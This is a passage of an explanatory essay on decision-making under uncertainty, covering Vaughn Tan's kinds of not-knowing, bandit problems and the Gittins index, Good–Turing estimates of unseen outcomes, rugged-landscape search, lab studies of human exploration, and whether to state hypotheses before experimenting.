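The more useful difference is that a bet on the moths succeeds only if they eat the cactus, while an experiment can be worthwhile even if they don't, provided she designs it so that failure teaches her something. This is one of Tan's rules for a good experiment. Bayesians value information too, and can calculate the most a manufacturer should pay for a market survey, but they need a list of the survey's possible findings to do so. Before it occurred to her that the moths might eat native plants, the conservationist couldn't have calculated the value of finding that out.

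### What to call it

Tan writes about the spaces of possible actions and possible outcomes, and in *Not-knowing discussion #10* (2023) also about "the space of value not-knowing". He uses "formal risk" only where people already know all the actions and outcomes, so there would be nothing left to explore in a space of formal risks. Describing his advice as using trial and error to explore a "risk space" would therefore be an interpretation that goes against his vocabulary.

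Tan thinks the name people give a situation affects how they understand it, and so what they do. He complains that people "overload" the word "risk" by using it when they don't know the odds, and then apply methods that need the odds, such as expected value. They also "appropriate" the word "uncertainty" for things they can calculate. Both habits make the unknown seem more manageable than it is, which Tan thinks people find comforting. In *Strategies for different uncertainties* (2024), he calls unacknowledged fear one of the biggest barriers to handling uncertainty well.

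Plenty of evidence shows that people confuse the words. Ten people at one of Tan's meetings came up with eight informal meanings of "risk". It is harder to show that the confusion causes bad decisions. One of Tan's examples is the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which people blamed on poor risk management. But the bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, whose prices fall when interest rates rise. Banks know how to calculate that danger, so the case looks at least partly like a failure to manage an ordinary risk.

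The lawsuit in Tan's list of causal gaps suggests a different explanation. An investment manager called Alex wants a hedge fund to pay for the case in return for a share of any damages. The law is too new for anyone to estimate the odds well, but the fund's standard spreadsheet requires a range of probabilities, so Alex supplies one and the committee relies on it. Alex might know that the situation is uncertain and say so, but the spreadsheet would still require probabilities. To fix this, the fund would have to change its spreadsheet or let managers say that a number would be misleading, which is one of Tan's tools for causal not-knowing.

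Tan's main example of appropriation is machine learning. Suppose a program labels photographs as mugs or twigs. Its developers can test it on 1,000 labelled photographs that it wasn't trained on, and let it give both labels when neither is a clear match, so that its answer includes the right label 95% of the time. They can expect it to do about as well on more photographs of the same sort. Researchers call this "uncertainty quantification". Tan objects that it measures something close to formal risk, and that the name suggests they have brought under control the uncertainty that Knight thought nobody could measure. The 95% figure doesn't apply if a self-driving car uses the program and meets an object unlike anything in those 1,000 photographs.

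*Not-knowing discussion #5* (2023) is milder than the charge of "false advertising" in its full title. It lists four things that the field calls uncertainty. Ambiguity in data and differences in how people experience the world seem to be true uncertainty, but poor data and opaque models may not be.

Researchers can reply that they took the word "uncertainty" from elsewhere. Scientific American's *People Have Very Different Understandings of Even the Simplest Words* describes workshops in which De Meyer shows economists and climate scientists that they mean different things by it. Most scientists think of uncertainty as something they can quantify, while economists think of it as more like doubt. Knight said in 1921 that he would use the word only for what people can't measure, which suggests that others were already using it more broadly.

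Researchers in the field don't generally claim to have mastered the unknown either. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls uncertainty quantification an open problem, and Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues think the current methods have serious limitations. Montgomery, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) argue that some forms of uncertainty "cannot be reduced to percentages", and want professional communities to develop other ways of expressing them. Tan's point about confusion is better supported. Trivedi and Nord (2025), in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, complain that the terminology is inconsistent across disciplines.

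### Whether the four kinds come apart

Not-knowing about values has the best claim to be a separate kind. The drinks firm's two owners disagreed about the reserve of sugar but agreed about everything else. Sahlin et al. think that doubt about how to rank values is very important and that people usually neglect it. In health care, for example, officials may have to choose between paying for womb transplants and fighting malaria.

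The other three overlap more. Two of Tan's five sources of causal not-knowing are unknown actions and unknown outcomes, since nobody can know the likelihood of an outcome they haven't thought of. Tan's 2024 summary puts actions and outcomes in one entry with one explanation, that they are more complex and changeable than people expect. As Dubach describes it in *Three Kinds of Not-Knowing*, Zeckhauser's older scheme has three steps: risk, uncertainty about the odds of known outcomes, and ignorance of the outcomes themselves. Each step involves less knowledge than the one before, which avoids the overlap, but the scheme has no category for the quarrel between the two owners.

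Questions of value are also hard to separate from questions of fact when the values belong to somebody else. Tan says that a start-up looking for a product people want is exploring what is valuable. That is a question of value for the customers, but for the start-up it is a factual question of whether they will buy, which it can answer by offering the product for sale. Tan himself says that start-ups explore by changing direction when something doesn't work, which is trial and error and not the negotiation he prescribes for values. The fracking supporter may not have changed values either, but may always have cared about clean water and only now learned about an outcome, that fracking can pollute it.

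The scheme is supposed to tell people what to do next, so mistaking one kind of not-knowing for another can lead them to the wrong step. A company that treats its customers' tastes as a question of values might hold meetings about its purpose when it needed a cheap trial sale. People could avoid the mistake by asking what would resolve the question. With more evidence, the company would learn whether customers will buy, but that evidence wouldn't settle the quarrel between the owners.

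### How strict formal risk is

Tan defines formal risk so narrowly that he thinks it practically never occurs outside things like tossing a fair coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that people very rarely know probabilities with certainty. But a definition this narrow can't help much in sorting real decisions, because it excludes fire insurance from formal risk along with the RNA start-up.

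Tan also says that expected-value methods need exact and correct probabilities, and fail outright without them. That is too strong, because these methods can tolerate some error in the probabilities, and how much depends on the decision. The drinks firm, for example, needed to know only whether the chance of a shortfall was above or below 12.2%.

Tan's warning is more justified when something is missing from the list. If the conservationist hasn't thought of native plants, allowing for error in her 70% estimate won't reveal them. Tan can make that point without the strict definition.

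### Whether anyone has tested the advice

Tan admits that it is hard to learn from the results of acting differently under uncertainty. According to notes from the November 2023 discussion, this is because people avoid such situations, the results take a long time to arrive, and it is difficult to tell which action produced them. The same obstacles make it hard to find out whether his advice works.

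The closest thing to a trial is a series of workshops that Tan describes in *The "good" experiment* (2023). He ran them for dealmakers at an investment bank, members of an agricultural commodity association, and leaders of companies in an investment fund's portfolio. Each person had to design one experiment that would teach them something about their business, then shrink it until they could run it immediately within a budget they controlled. Tan reports that every participant managed this, which shows that people can learn to design small experiments in a workshop. He doesn't say how many people ran their experiments or what the results were.

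Other support is indirect. Tan notes that the United Nations Development Programme has moved from single projects to portfolios, which shows that an organisation found the idea attractive. He also cites research supporting many small experiments when a few rare results are far larger than the rest. But that research concerns distributions of results, whereas Tan's advice is meant for people who can't yet say what the results might be. NTU's *Why Some People Thrive in Uncertainty While Others Freeze* summarises research on people's attitudes to uncertainty, not on whether dividing it into four kinds helps.

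The scheme could be tested in two fairly cheap ways. Several people who have learned it could each identify the kinds of not-knowing in the same fifty descriptions of business decisions. If they often disagreed, people could not rely on the scheme to choose a response. Researchers could also teach the four kinds to some teams, chosen at random, and teach the others only to run small, varied experiments. If both groups did equally well, the fourfold division would add nothing to the benefit of the experiments.

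## When trial and error can map a set of possibilities

Tan recommends many small experiments but offers no way to calculate how much a trial is worth. Mathematicians can calculate this in a simpler case, where someone has a complete list of options but doesn't know what each one pays. They call it the multi-armed bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines, learns about each one only by playing it, and wants to win the largest total.

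### What one trial is worth

Suppose option A pays 5 every round. Option B either pays 10 every round or never pays anything, and the player thinks there is a 30% chance that it pays. One round of B is worth 3 on average, so a player with only one round should choose A.

A player with ten rounds should try B first. If B pays, the player stays with it and collects 100. If it doesn't, the player switches to A and collects 45 from the other nine rounds. The average is 61.5, compared with 50 for playing A throughout. Trying B gives up an average of 2 in the first round, because A pays 5 and B averages 3. In return, the player has a 30% chance of an extra 5 in each of the nine remaining rounds, which adds an average of 13.5.

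| Rounds to play | A throughout | B first, then whichever is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 16 |
| 10 | 50 | 61.5 |

Trying B is worthwhile in games of three or more rounds, and most worthwhile in the first round. A player who waits until the last of ten rounds to try B averages only 48, because no rounds are left to use what they learn.

The 30% doesn't have to be accurate. With n rounds to play, trying B first is better whenever the chance that it pays is above 1/(n + 1), which is about 9% for ten rounds and just under 5% for twenty. Suppose the player can say only that the chance is between 5% and 40%. With ten rounds, the player can't tell from this range whether trying B is better. With twenty, trying B has the higher expected value at every point in the range, so even a player following the worst-case rule or Bewley's rule would try it.

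This depends on the 30% being the player's doubt about what kind of option B is. If the player instead knew that B paid 10 at random in three rounds out of ten, they would learn nothing by playing it, and A would be better however many rounds remained.

### Choosing what to try next

When there are several unknown options and each may need many trials, there are far too many possible plans to compare one by one. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) retell a story about an eminent mathematician who, when asked what he would say if he heard that the bandit problem had been solved, replied that it "is not of such a nature that it can be solved". But the statistician John Gittins had already solved it, and he published the solution with a colleague, Jones, in 1974.

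Gittins gave every option a score, and the player always picks the option with the highest one. The score is the sure payment per round that would be exactly as good as being free to try the option and give it up at any time. The player can work out each option's score without considering the others, and this saves so much calculation that *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) describes the result as a landmark. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) expresses the score as the best average payoff the player can get by choosing when to stop:

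index = expected discounted payoff before stopping ÷ expected discounted number of rounds before stopping

"Discounted" means that later rounds count for less. Suppose each round counts nine tenths as much as the one before, as though the game had a one-in-ten chance of ending after every round. The best way to play B is to stop if the first round pays nothing and otherwise to continue forever. If B pays in the first round, the discounted payoffs total 100 and the discounted rounds total 10. The expected payoff is therefore 30 (30% of 100), and the expected number of rounds is 3.7 (30% of 10 plus 70% of 1). Dividing the payoff by the rounds gives B an index of 8.1. B is therefore as good as a sure 8.1 per round, and the player should try it before A. If each round counted only half as much as the one before, B's index would be 4.6 and the player should stay with A.

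An index can also favour a long shot over an option that looks better. In an example from Scully and Terenin, someone has a box containing 10 and can open either or both of two closed boxes for 1 each, but can keep the contents of only one box. The first closed box has a one-in-two chance of containing 14, the second has a one-in-five chance of containing 18, and each is otherwise empty.

If she could open only one box, she should choose the first, which would leave her 11 on average after the fee, compared with 10.6 for the second. Since she can open both, her best plan is to start with the second box and open the first only if the second is empty. This averages 11.4, compared with 11.3 for the opposite order. A box's index is the amount she would need to have already for opening it to be no longer worth the fee. The index is 13 for the second box and 12 for the first. She can try the long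 shot first because the 10 is still there if it fails.

Gittins's theorem assumes that the game has no fixed end and that each round counts a fixed fraction as much as the one before, so it doesn't strictly apply to a game of ten rounds. Scully and Terenin add that the index can stop being the best guide when new options turn up in an arbitrary way. New options turn up this way for someone who is still thinking of things to try.

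The index also needs odds before the first trial, such as the 30% for B. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a rule that needs none. It requires only that payoffs lie between known limits, which they set at 0 and 1. The player tries every option once and from then on picks the one with the highest score:

score = average payoff so far + √(2 ln n ÷ number of trials of this option)

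Here n is the total number of trials across all options, and ln is the natural logarithm. The square root is a bonus for options the player knows little about. Suppose one option has averaged 0.6 over 100 trials and another has averaged 0.4 over 5. Their scores are 0.91 and 1.76, so the player tries the less familiar option again. If it still averages 0.4 after 50 trials, the scores are 0.92 and 0.85, and the player goes back to the first.

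Auer and colleagues proved a limit on the rule's regret, the amount a player can expect to lose by not playing the best option every time. With two options, the expected loss after n plays is at most 8 ln n ÷ gap + 4.3 × gap, where the gap is the difference between their average payoffs. If one machine pays 1 on 90% of plays and the other on 60%, the limit after 100,000 plays is about 308, while alternating between the machines would lose 15,000 on average. After 1,000 plays, though, the limit is about 186, more than the 150 that alternating would lose. The guarantee is useful over thousands of plays but not over ten.

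*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) calls the principle "optimism in face of uncertainty". The player assumes each option is as good as the evidence plausibly allows, the opposite of Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule. A player who is too optimistic about an option tries it and discovers the mistake, while one who is too pessimistic may never try it and so never find out.

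### Results that nobody has listed

The gambler knows which machines there are and what kinds of payouts they give, but the conservationist doesn't have a list of everything the moths might do. If she estimates probabilities by counting the results of her trials, she assigns zero probability to any result she hasn't seen.

Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good found a way to estimate the missing part. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces it to their work at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s. The Good–Turing estimate is:

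chance that the next result is new ≈ number of results seen exactly once ÷ number of trials

If 5 of 50 trials gave results that appeared only once, there is about a 10% chance that the next trial will give something new. We can see why by picking one of the 50 trials at random and imagining that it came last. Its result would have been new only if none of the other 49 had produced it, which is true of 5 trials out of 50. Geneticists use the same reasoning to judge how many more genomes they need to sequence to find most of the variants.

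The estimate assumes that the trials are independent and that conditions stay the same. Even then, it is rough when there are few trials. The limits in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) imply a typical error, in the least favourable case, of about 11 percentage points after 50 trials and about 1 point after 5,000. An estimate of zero does not mean that the list is complete, because a result with a 1% chance of occurring in each trial stays hidden through 50 trials about 60% of the time. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no method can estimate the unseen share reliably for every possible pattern of results without some assumption about the pattern.

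The answer also depends on what counts as the same result. If the conservationist records the exact weight of cactus eaten, every result will be unique and the estimated chance of something new will be 100%. If she records only whether the moths ate any cactus, she will soon have seen both results several times and the estimate will be zero. Knight's insurers had the same trouble deciding which buildings to count together. Her categories have to be fine enough to separate moths that eat native plants from moths that don't, and she can't be sure they are until she has thought of native plants.

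The estimate still gives her something she lacked. Her 10% for an unknown outcome was only a supposition, but fifty glasshouse trials with five one-off results would give her a reason for it, at least for the next glasshouse. (The open countryside might have many more surprises.)

### Getting stuck on a small hill

Sometimes there are too many possible actions for anyone to try them all. A firm with twenty yes-or-no choices to make about a product can combine them in more than a million ways. If each choice adds or subtracts a fixed amount of value regardless of the others, the firm can still find the best version in 21 trials, by testing one version and then changing each choice in turn. But if the choices affect one another, this method may miss the best version.

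Suppose the drinks firm can make its drink sweet or dry, put it in cans or bottles, and sell it through supermarkets or restaurants. The table gives invented profits in millions of dollars.

| | Supermarkets | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Sweet, in cans | 6 | 2 |
| Sweet, in bottles | 4 | 5 |
| Dry, in cans | 3 | 4 |
| Dry, in bottles | 3 | 10 |

The firm now sells a sweet drink in cans through supermarkets and makes a profit of $6 million. If it changes only the recipe, profit falls to $3 million. Changing only the container gives $4 million, and changing only the outlet gives $2 million. After trying each change separately, the firm might reasonably conclude that it already has the best product. To make $10 million, it would have to change all three at once.

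Researchers picture such a set of options as a landscape, with similar options next to each other and better ones higher up. When choices don't interact, there is one hill and every step upwards leads towards its top. When choices interact, the landscape is rugged, with several hills, and a person who takes only upward steps may finish on a small one. The management scholar Daniel Levinthal used this picture to model firms in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997). In his model, the peak a firm finds depends partly on where it started, so its form at founding continues to affect it later. In the drinks example, a firm that always makes the best single improvement ends at $6 million from four of the eight starting points and at $10 million from the other four.

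Levinthal's result comes from a model, not from a survey of real firms, but it gives a reason to vary trials as Tan advises. Trials spread over the landscape are more likely to land on the slope of the higher hill than trials close together. The result also implies that a run of failed small changes gives a firm good evidence that no small change will help, but no evidence about large ones.

### Five conditions

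A space of possible actions or outcomes is explorable if we can map it through repeated trials with losses we can bear. The game with A and B is explorable, and changing its details one at a time shows what makes a space explorable.

Someone has to be able to come up with the options. The player can't try B without knowing that it exists. People can often produce new options by recombining old ones, as the drinks firm did when it got eight products from three two-way choices. But varying the density of the moths won't give the conservationist the idea of using goats, so she needs to get ideas from elsewhere, such as by asking farmers.

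Trials have to be repeatable, or at least similar enough for one to inform the next. With only one or two rounds to play, trying B isn't worth it. Repetition also makes up for poor information. Suppose the player can't see whether B has paid and relies on a report that is right only 70% of the time. After one good report, the chance that B pays rises from 30% to 50%, which makes B worth 5 per round, no more than A, so a single trial can't improve the player's choice. After two good reports the chance is 70%, and B is clearly better.

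So people have to be able to read the results soon enough to act on them. A player who learned what B paid only after the tenth round would learn it too late. A cook trying out a new dish can ask the diners that evening, but someone trying out a new school curriculum may have to wait ten years to see what became of the pupils, and by then other things will have changed too.

Conditions also have to stay the same for long enough to use what a trial reveals. Suppose that before each round there is some chance that whether B pays is decided again, with the same 30% chance that it does. Even in a game with no end, trying B is worthwhile only if that chance of a new draw is below about 43% per round. Above that, B doesn't keep paying for long enough, on average, to make up for the expected loss from trying it.

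Some methods need weaker assumptions. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, drops all statistical assumptions about how the payoffs arise. Cesa-Bianchi's *Multiarmed Bandits in the Worst Case* surveys such methods and gives limits on their losses that hold for any sequence of payoffs. But these limits compare the player with someone who used the single best machine throughout. If every machine is good for a while and then bad, that person does badly too, so doing almost as well as them is still a poor result.

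Finally, the player has to be able to absorb the losses from mistakes. If the player lost an extra 16 in discovering that B doesn't pay, trying B over ten rounds would still be slightly better than playing A. If the extra loss were 17, it would be slightly worse. The player also couldn't learn anything more after a loss large enough to end the game.

These conditions can partly make up for one another. Slower change allows more trials, and cheaper trials make unreliable results more tolerable. A restaurant kitchen meets all of the conditions well, which helps to explain why Tan found so much successful trial and error there. The manufacturer's factory extension meets most of them poorly, because he will build only one and will learn the result after he has spent the money.

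### Whether such a space was ever beyond measurement

If repeated trials can supply the odds, the situation may have been a risk that nobody had measured. A follower of Knight can accept this, because people can count cases when a set of possibilities can be explored, as the champagne producer did by filling bottles. On this view, trial and error turns unmeasured risk into measured risk, and true uncertainty remains only when one of the conditions fails.

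A Bayesian would say that the player had a probability all along and the trials merely revised it. The worked case supports this up to a point, because calculating the value of a trial of B required a probability, or at least a range. A player who follows the rule that Auer and colleagues analysed can do well in the long run without either. But the rule's guarantee becomes useful only after thousands of plays, so a player with ten rounds still needs some prior judgement about B. That judgement may be a range. *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty* (2019) proves a version of the index theorem for a player who uses a set of probabilities instead of one.

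The two sides would often make the same choice, since with twenty rounds every probability from 5% to 40% favours trying B. They disagree when the range includes the break-even point, and also about how the player knows that the conditions hold. Trials can partly check whether they do. If B pays for five rounds and then stops, the player learns that it can change. But fifty trials without a rare result are weak evidence that no such result exists.

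Knight's followers have the stronger argument about unlisted results. The conservationist can use her trials to estimate the chance of a surprise, but she can't put a value on the surprise until she has seen it.

### How people explore

People do seem to explore more when they have more choices ahead of them. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, pooled data from 1,392 people playing a game with two slot machines. In each game, players made four set plays, then had either one free choice or six. On their first free choice, players with six were more likely to pick the machine they knew less about, and they also chose more erratically. Computer models could predict about 81% of first free choices by players with one, and 73% by players with six. Even flexible neural networks left a similar gap, so Luo and colleagues concluded that much of the extra variation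 really is random. Choosing at random is an easy way to explore, though it wastes trials on options that a player already knows to be poor.

People don't always explore what they know least about. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy (2026) had 194 people explore four tables, each with two decks of coloured cards. On every turn, a player chose between two of the tables and turned over a card. After a random number of turns, the player earned 25 cents for each table where they correctly said which deck held more of a particular colour. Exploring itself earned no money, so the only reason to do it was to learn.

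Participants usually chose the table they were less sure about. But when they knew very little about either table, as happened on about a fifth of turns, they preferred the more familiar one. Abir and colleagues suggest that this habit saves mental effort, and report that it didn't impair learning. People who did it more tended to score better in the test, but apparently because they were better at exploring in general. Once the researchers allowed for that, doing it more went with worse scores. They couldn't measure the saving in effort directly, so they inferred it from another habit, repeating the previous choice, which made decisions quicker.

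Zhao, Vélez and Griffiths, in *Higher Uncertainty Leads to Less Exploration in a Combinatorial Discovery Game* (2024), studied people who make new things by combining old ones. Their 300 participants had ten turns in each game. On each turn they could collect points from a crystal, initially worth 100, or try to fuse two crystals into one worth 50% more. Crystals came in four shapes, which made ten kinds of pair. One kind fused 80% of the time and the other nine 20%. "Experts" knew which kind usually fused, while "novices" knew only that one kind did.

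By the paper's formula, an expert does best by fusing seven times and then collecting for three turns, which yields about 3,160 points on average. Someone who only collects gets 1,000. Fusing a pair with a 20% chance of success is never worthwhile in so short a game. A novice who picks a kind at random has a 26% chance of success on the first attempt, and so has much less incentive to start.

The novices made fewer attempts than the experts and earned fewer points, as the researchers' model of a rational learner had predicted, so their caution may have been sensible. They also varied their attempts more. After one attempt, experts tried the same kind of pair again 92% of the time, and novices 45% of the time. The novices explored less in the sense that they tried to make new crystals less often, but they searched more widely among the kinds of pair. The experts had little to search for, since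 they already knew the odds.

In *State Sensitivity in an Additive Discovery Game*, Hong, Wang and Zhao (2025) had 200 people play a similar game and told them that every fusion had a 60% chance of success. Each success added a fixed amount to the crystal's value. Suppose the first three fusions in a ten-round game all succeed, so the crystal pays 4 units a round instead of 1. Collecting for the remaining seven rounds brings 28 units, while one more fusion followed by six rounds of collecting averages 27.6, so the player should stop fusing. Players actually fused more after early luck than after early failures, and generally fused too much. Although they had been told the chance of success, they revised it after a few results. Lucky players later put it above 60%, and unlucky players put it below.

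These studies don't show that people generally explore too little or too much, and the setting matters a good deal. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more* reports more exploration when people might lose than when they might only gain. *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More*, a study of a changing environment, found people both curious about new rewards and wary of options they knew little about. All the games were short, low-stakes and designed to be explorable, so they can't show how people behave when they don't know whether a set of possibilities can be explored.

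### Waiting until it is safe to act

*The Learning Trap*, an essay that Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote for a competition, uses a computer simulation to show the losses that extreme caution can cause. Dan Pandori, a software engineer, posted the essay after reproducing the results. It responds to Anthony DiGiovanni's argument that people know too little about the long-run consequences of their actions to compare those actions by how much good they do overall.

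In each of the simulation's 500 rounds, agents could choose one of ten options or take a safe option worth nothing. About half of the ten were harmful. One agent was an ordinary Bayesian. Two others began with a wide range of estimates for each option, from clearly harmful to clearly good. One of these two chose an option only if its lowest estimate for that option was above zero, and otherwise took the safe option. The other chose at random among the options its estimates had not yet ruled out.

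| Agent | Average total over 300 runs |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | about 661 |
| Wide range, picks at random | about 670 |
| Wide range, keeps to the default | 0 |

The agent that kept to the default never acted in any run. With no data, its lowest estimates were all negative, and because it never acted, it never got any data. This follows from the agent's rule and its starting range, so the 300 runs weren't needed to show it. The random picker's result is more informative. That agent started out as unsure as the default agent but did as well as the Bayesian, because its trials soon eliminated the bad options. Not committing to odds at the start barely hurt an agent's results, provided the agent was willing to try things.

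The simulated world could be explored, though, because its options were stable, results came quickly and losses were bearable. In a second simulation, agents made a single choice and never learned its result. Their best guess was unrelated to the truth by design, so acting on it did no better than tossing a coin. This result also follows from the set-up.

The essay's last model resembles the game with A and B. A familiar activity yields 1 per round. An unfamiliar one either yields 2 per round or does a single harm of 50, after which the agent returns to the familiar one. Exploring is better if the chance that the unfamiliar activity yields 2 exceeds 34% with 100 rounds left, or 9% with 500. Someone with 500 rounds left should therefore explore even if she can say only that the chance is between 15% and 90%. A follower of Bewley escapes the trap by comparing whole plans, "explore and then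 adapt" against "never explore", instead of single actions.

DiGiovanni replied that the argument had never favoured inaction, and that discovering some new considerations is far from discovering all the ones that matter. DiGiovanni also pointed out that people don't know how many rounds they have. This last objection seriously weakens the model's conclusion, because at 15% exploring is better only if at least 290 rounds remain. Someone who can't rule out a shorter future again can't compare the two plans.

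## Whether to state a hypothesis before trying something

Vaughn Tan wants people to write down what they expect and why before the first trial, even when they face true uncertainty. Others think that people starting something new know too little to make a useful prediction, and should act first and interpret the results afterwards.

### Saying why it should work

In *The "good" experiment*, Tan says that before she starts, an experimenter needs a hypothesis about a mechanism, which is the reason an action should lead to a result. She also needs to know in advance what she will do if the results support the hypothesis and what she will do if they don't.

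Tan gives the example of a website testing the hypothesis that visitors will click on advertisements more often if they have a higher-contrast background, because visitors will notice them more. If clicks go up, the firm makes its backgrounds higher-contrast. If they don't, there are at least two explanations. Noticing an advertisement may not make people click on it, or contrast may be a poor way of getting it noticed. Tan calls contrast an "operationalisation", meaning one way of putting the mechanism, noticeability, into practice. The firm can then try others, such as larger type or a different position on the page.

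If the firm had written down only that contrast would bring more clicks, a failure would have given it no idea what to try next. But because the firm distinguishes the mechanism from its implementation, it can keep blaming the implementation if type size and position fail too. It would do better to measure noticing as well as clicking, for instance by asking visitors which advertisements they remember.

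| | Clicks go up | Clicks don't go up |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors remember the high-contrast advertisements better | The hypothesis survives, so use high contrast | Being noticed doesn't bring clicks, so drop the mechanism |
| Visitors remember them no better | Contrast works for some other reason | Contrast doesn't get advertisements noticed, so try another way |

A test may also fail by chance, which is a serious possibility here because Tan advises people to keep their experiments very small. He does so partly because he thinks organisations dislike anything that might fail, and a cheap, quick experiment can go unnoticed until it has produced some evidence. He accepts that a small test is less reliable and leaves larger versions for later.

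Suppose that 2% of visitors click on an ordinary advertisement and 2.5% click on a high-contrast one. If 1,000 people see each version, the high-contrast one will get fewer clicks about 20% of the time. With 20,000 people for each, this will almost never happen. A firm that has run only the small test can't tell whether a poor result comes from a wrong mechanism, the wrong contrast or bad luck. Small tests work better when the effect is large, as when testing whether goats will eat prickly pear at all.

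Hart Posen, a professor of strategy, argues in Tuck School of Business' *Experimenting as an Entrepreneur* that founders should also decide beforehand how good a result has to be, because otherwise they judge noisy results inconsistently. The right pass mark depends on how much data each test will produce. Suppose a founder can approach 400 customers in a year, and an idea is worth pursuing only if at least 10% of customers would buy. If she tests one idea on all 400 and only 8% of customers would buy, the result will still reach 10% about 9% of the time. If she tests four such ideas on 100 customers each, each idea will reach 10% about 28% of the time. Requiring 12 buyers out of 100 lowers that to about 10%, but she will then also reject more good ideas. Posen's own results come from mathematical models of founders, which show what a consistent rule could achieve but don't measure how much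 real founders gain from one.

### Acting first and asking afterwards

Cedric Chin's essay on Commoncog begins with an intern who spent a summer watching him look for a way to produce business case studies in large numbers. She was surprised that he had no hypothesis. Chin was surprised too, because he was then publishing essays that told businesses to form and test hypotheses. But he had never hired a large group of writers at once, and had no idea what might go wrong or right.

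Chin likes a test for hypotheses that he learned from a friend, Crystal Widjaja, who says that a good conjecture about a product is debatable, testable and important if true. He finds that the test fails at the earliest stages of something uncertain. If a boss asks someone with some marketing experience to raise spending on Facebook ads from $5,000 to $50,000 a week, they can work out a plan. Suppose the boss instead asks them to move to China next week and open an office, though they have never visited the country and nobody in the company has tried what the office is meant to do. They can't imagine all the outcomes, so they struggle to make conjectures about them.

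According to Chin, good entrepreneurs in this position act to generate information, and only then ask what else they could do, what outcomes are possible, how those outcomes compare in value, and what causes what. Tan uses the matching kinds of not-knowing to choose an experiment, while Chin uses these four questions to interpret the results.

Suppose the conservationist puts a few moths in a glasshouse without making a prediction, and finds their caterpillars on a native lily. She can now think of another action, testing a different insect, and another possible outcome, the moths spreading to other native plants. She also has to ask how bad it would be to lose the lilies compared with keeping the cactus, and find out whether the caterpillars prefer lilies or had simply run out of cactus. A reader on the Commoncog forum wondered why anyone would ask about possible outcomes after the event.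 Another answered that the question covers both surprises that have already happened and further possibilities they bring to mind, as damage to one lily suggests damage to other plants.

Chin thinks good entrepreneurs succeed at this stage because of how they make sense of results, not how they design experiments. But like Tan's study of leading kitchens, this view is about successful people, and founders who failed may have worked the same way.

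Some of the disagreement with Tan is about timing. Chin recommends hypotheses once people know their field, and Tan asks only for a hypothesis as detailed as a person's current knowledge allows. Chin did guess that a group of writers could produce usable cases, and could have written that down. But Tan's rules are meant for people who lack the information to calculate expected values, and the person sent to China is one of them. Tan also dislikes the "action bias" he finds among people who learn from business experience. He thinks doing something appropriate is better than doing nothing, but doing just anything isn't. However, the person sent to China may not know what is appropriate until they have been there for a while.

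Tan's rules are also hard to reconcile with his own advice for unknown outcomes, which is to run varied trials and look for different results. If a conservationist could say beforehand what she would learn from every result, she would already have the list of possible results she was trying to complete. But she can make a prediction and watch for other things too. She might predict that the caterpillars will eat the cactus because they need its soft flesh, and still stock the glasshouse with whatever grows nearby. Making the prediction takes a few minutes. Testing it competes with looking for other results only for room and attention, since every lily she adds takes the place of a cactus, and with fewer cactuses she gets a less precise estimate of how much the caterpillars eat.

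### Experiments without a prediction

Scientists have often experimented without a theory to test. In 1997 the historian of science Friedrich Steinle and the philosopher Richard Burian independently called this "exploratory experimentation", and other scholars have since debated its definition. Steinle studied early work on electromagnetism, including André-Marie Ampère's experiments with a magnetic needle. He found that such experimenters typically follow a method even without a hypothesis. They systematically vary many conditions and look for stable rules, then for suitable concepts in which to state them.

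Burian's example was Jean Brachet, who wanted to know where and when nucleic acids such as DNA are found in the cell. Brachet checked several techniques against one another, so he could locate a substance without first settling what it did. Chin's advice includes no such cross-checking. A founder who hears from customers that a product is too expensive could check by changing the price for some of them, instead of relying on her skill at interpreting what they said.

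Theory can still guide exploration. In 2005 the philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall described how genomics researchers use "wide" instruments, which measure many things at once. They draw on existing theory to search efficiently, although they aren't testing a theory about what they are studying.

The philosopher Jutta Schickore objected in 2016 that such accounts describe how scientists worked but don't explain what is distinctive about the knowledge they produced. Beauchemin and Staley, in *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation*, respond by asking whether exploratory experiments form a distinct type. They draw four conditions from the literature: an exploratory experiment tests no prediction from an earlier theory, varies its conditions, helps to generate new concepts, and uses theory only in limited ways.

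They then test these conditions on searches at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Some searches look for the effects of one proposed new theory, while others look for any departure from established physics, whatever the cause. The broad searches are exploratory in spirit, but they also depend heavily on theory, because physicists need it to calculate what they would see if nothing new were there. Beauchemin and Staley conclude that the four conditions either fail to separate the two sorts of search or fail to explain why the difference matters. They think exploration is a context with its own aims and its own way of weighing the risks of different mistakes.

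Beauchemin and Staley drew up the four conditions themselves, and say that Steinle and Burian may never have intended such a list, so they haven't ruled out a better classification. Their suggestion that the purpose of a trial should determine how much evidence to ask for is more useful. The conservationist could run the same glasshouse trial for either of two purposes. If she is looking for side effects, her worst mistake would be to miss one, so she should follow up a single chewed lily leaf. If she is deciding whether the moths control the cactus well enough to release them, her worst mistake would be to believe that they do when they don't, so she should ask for strong evidence.

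### Measuring many things

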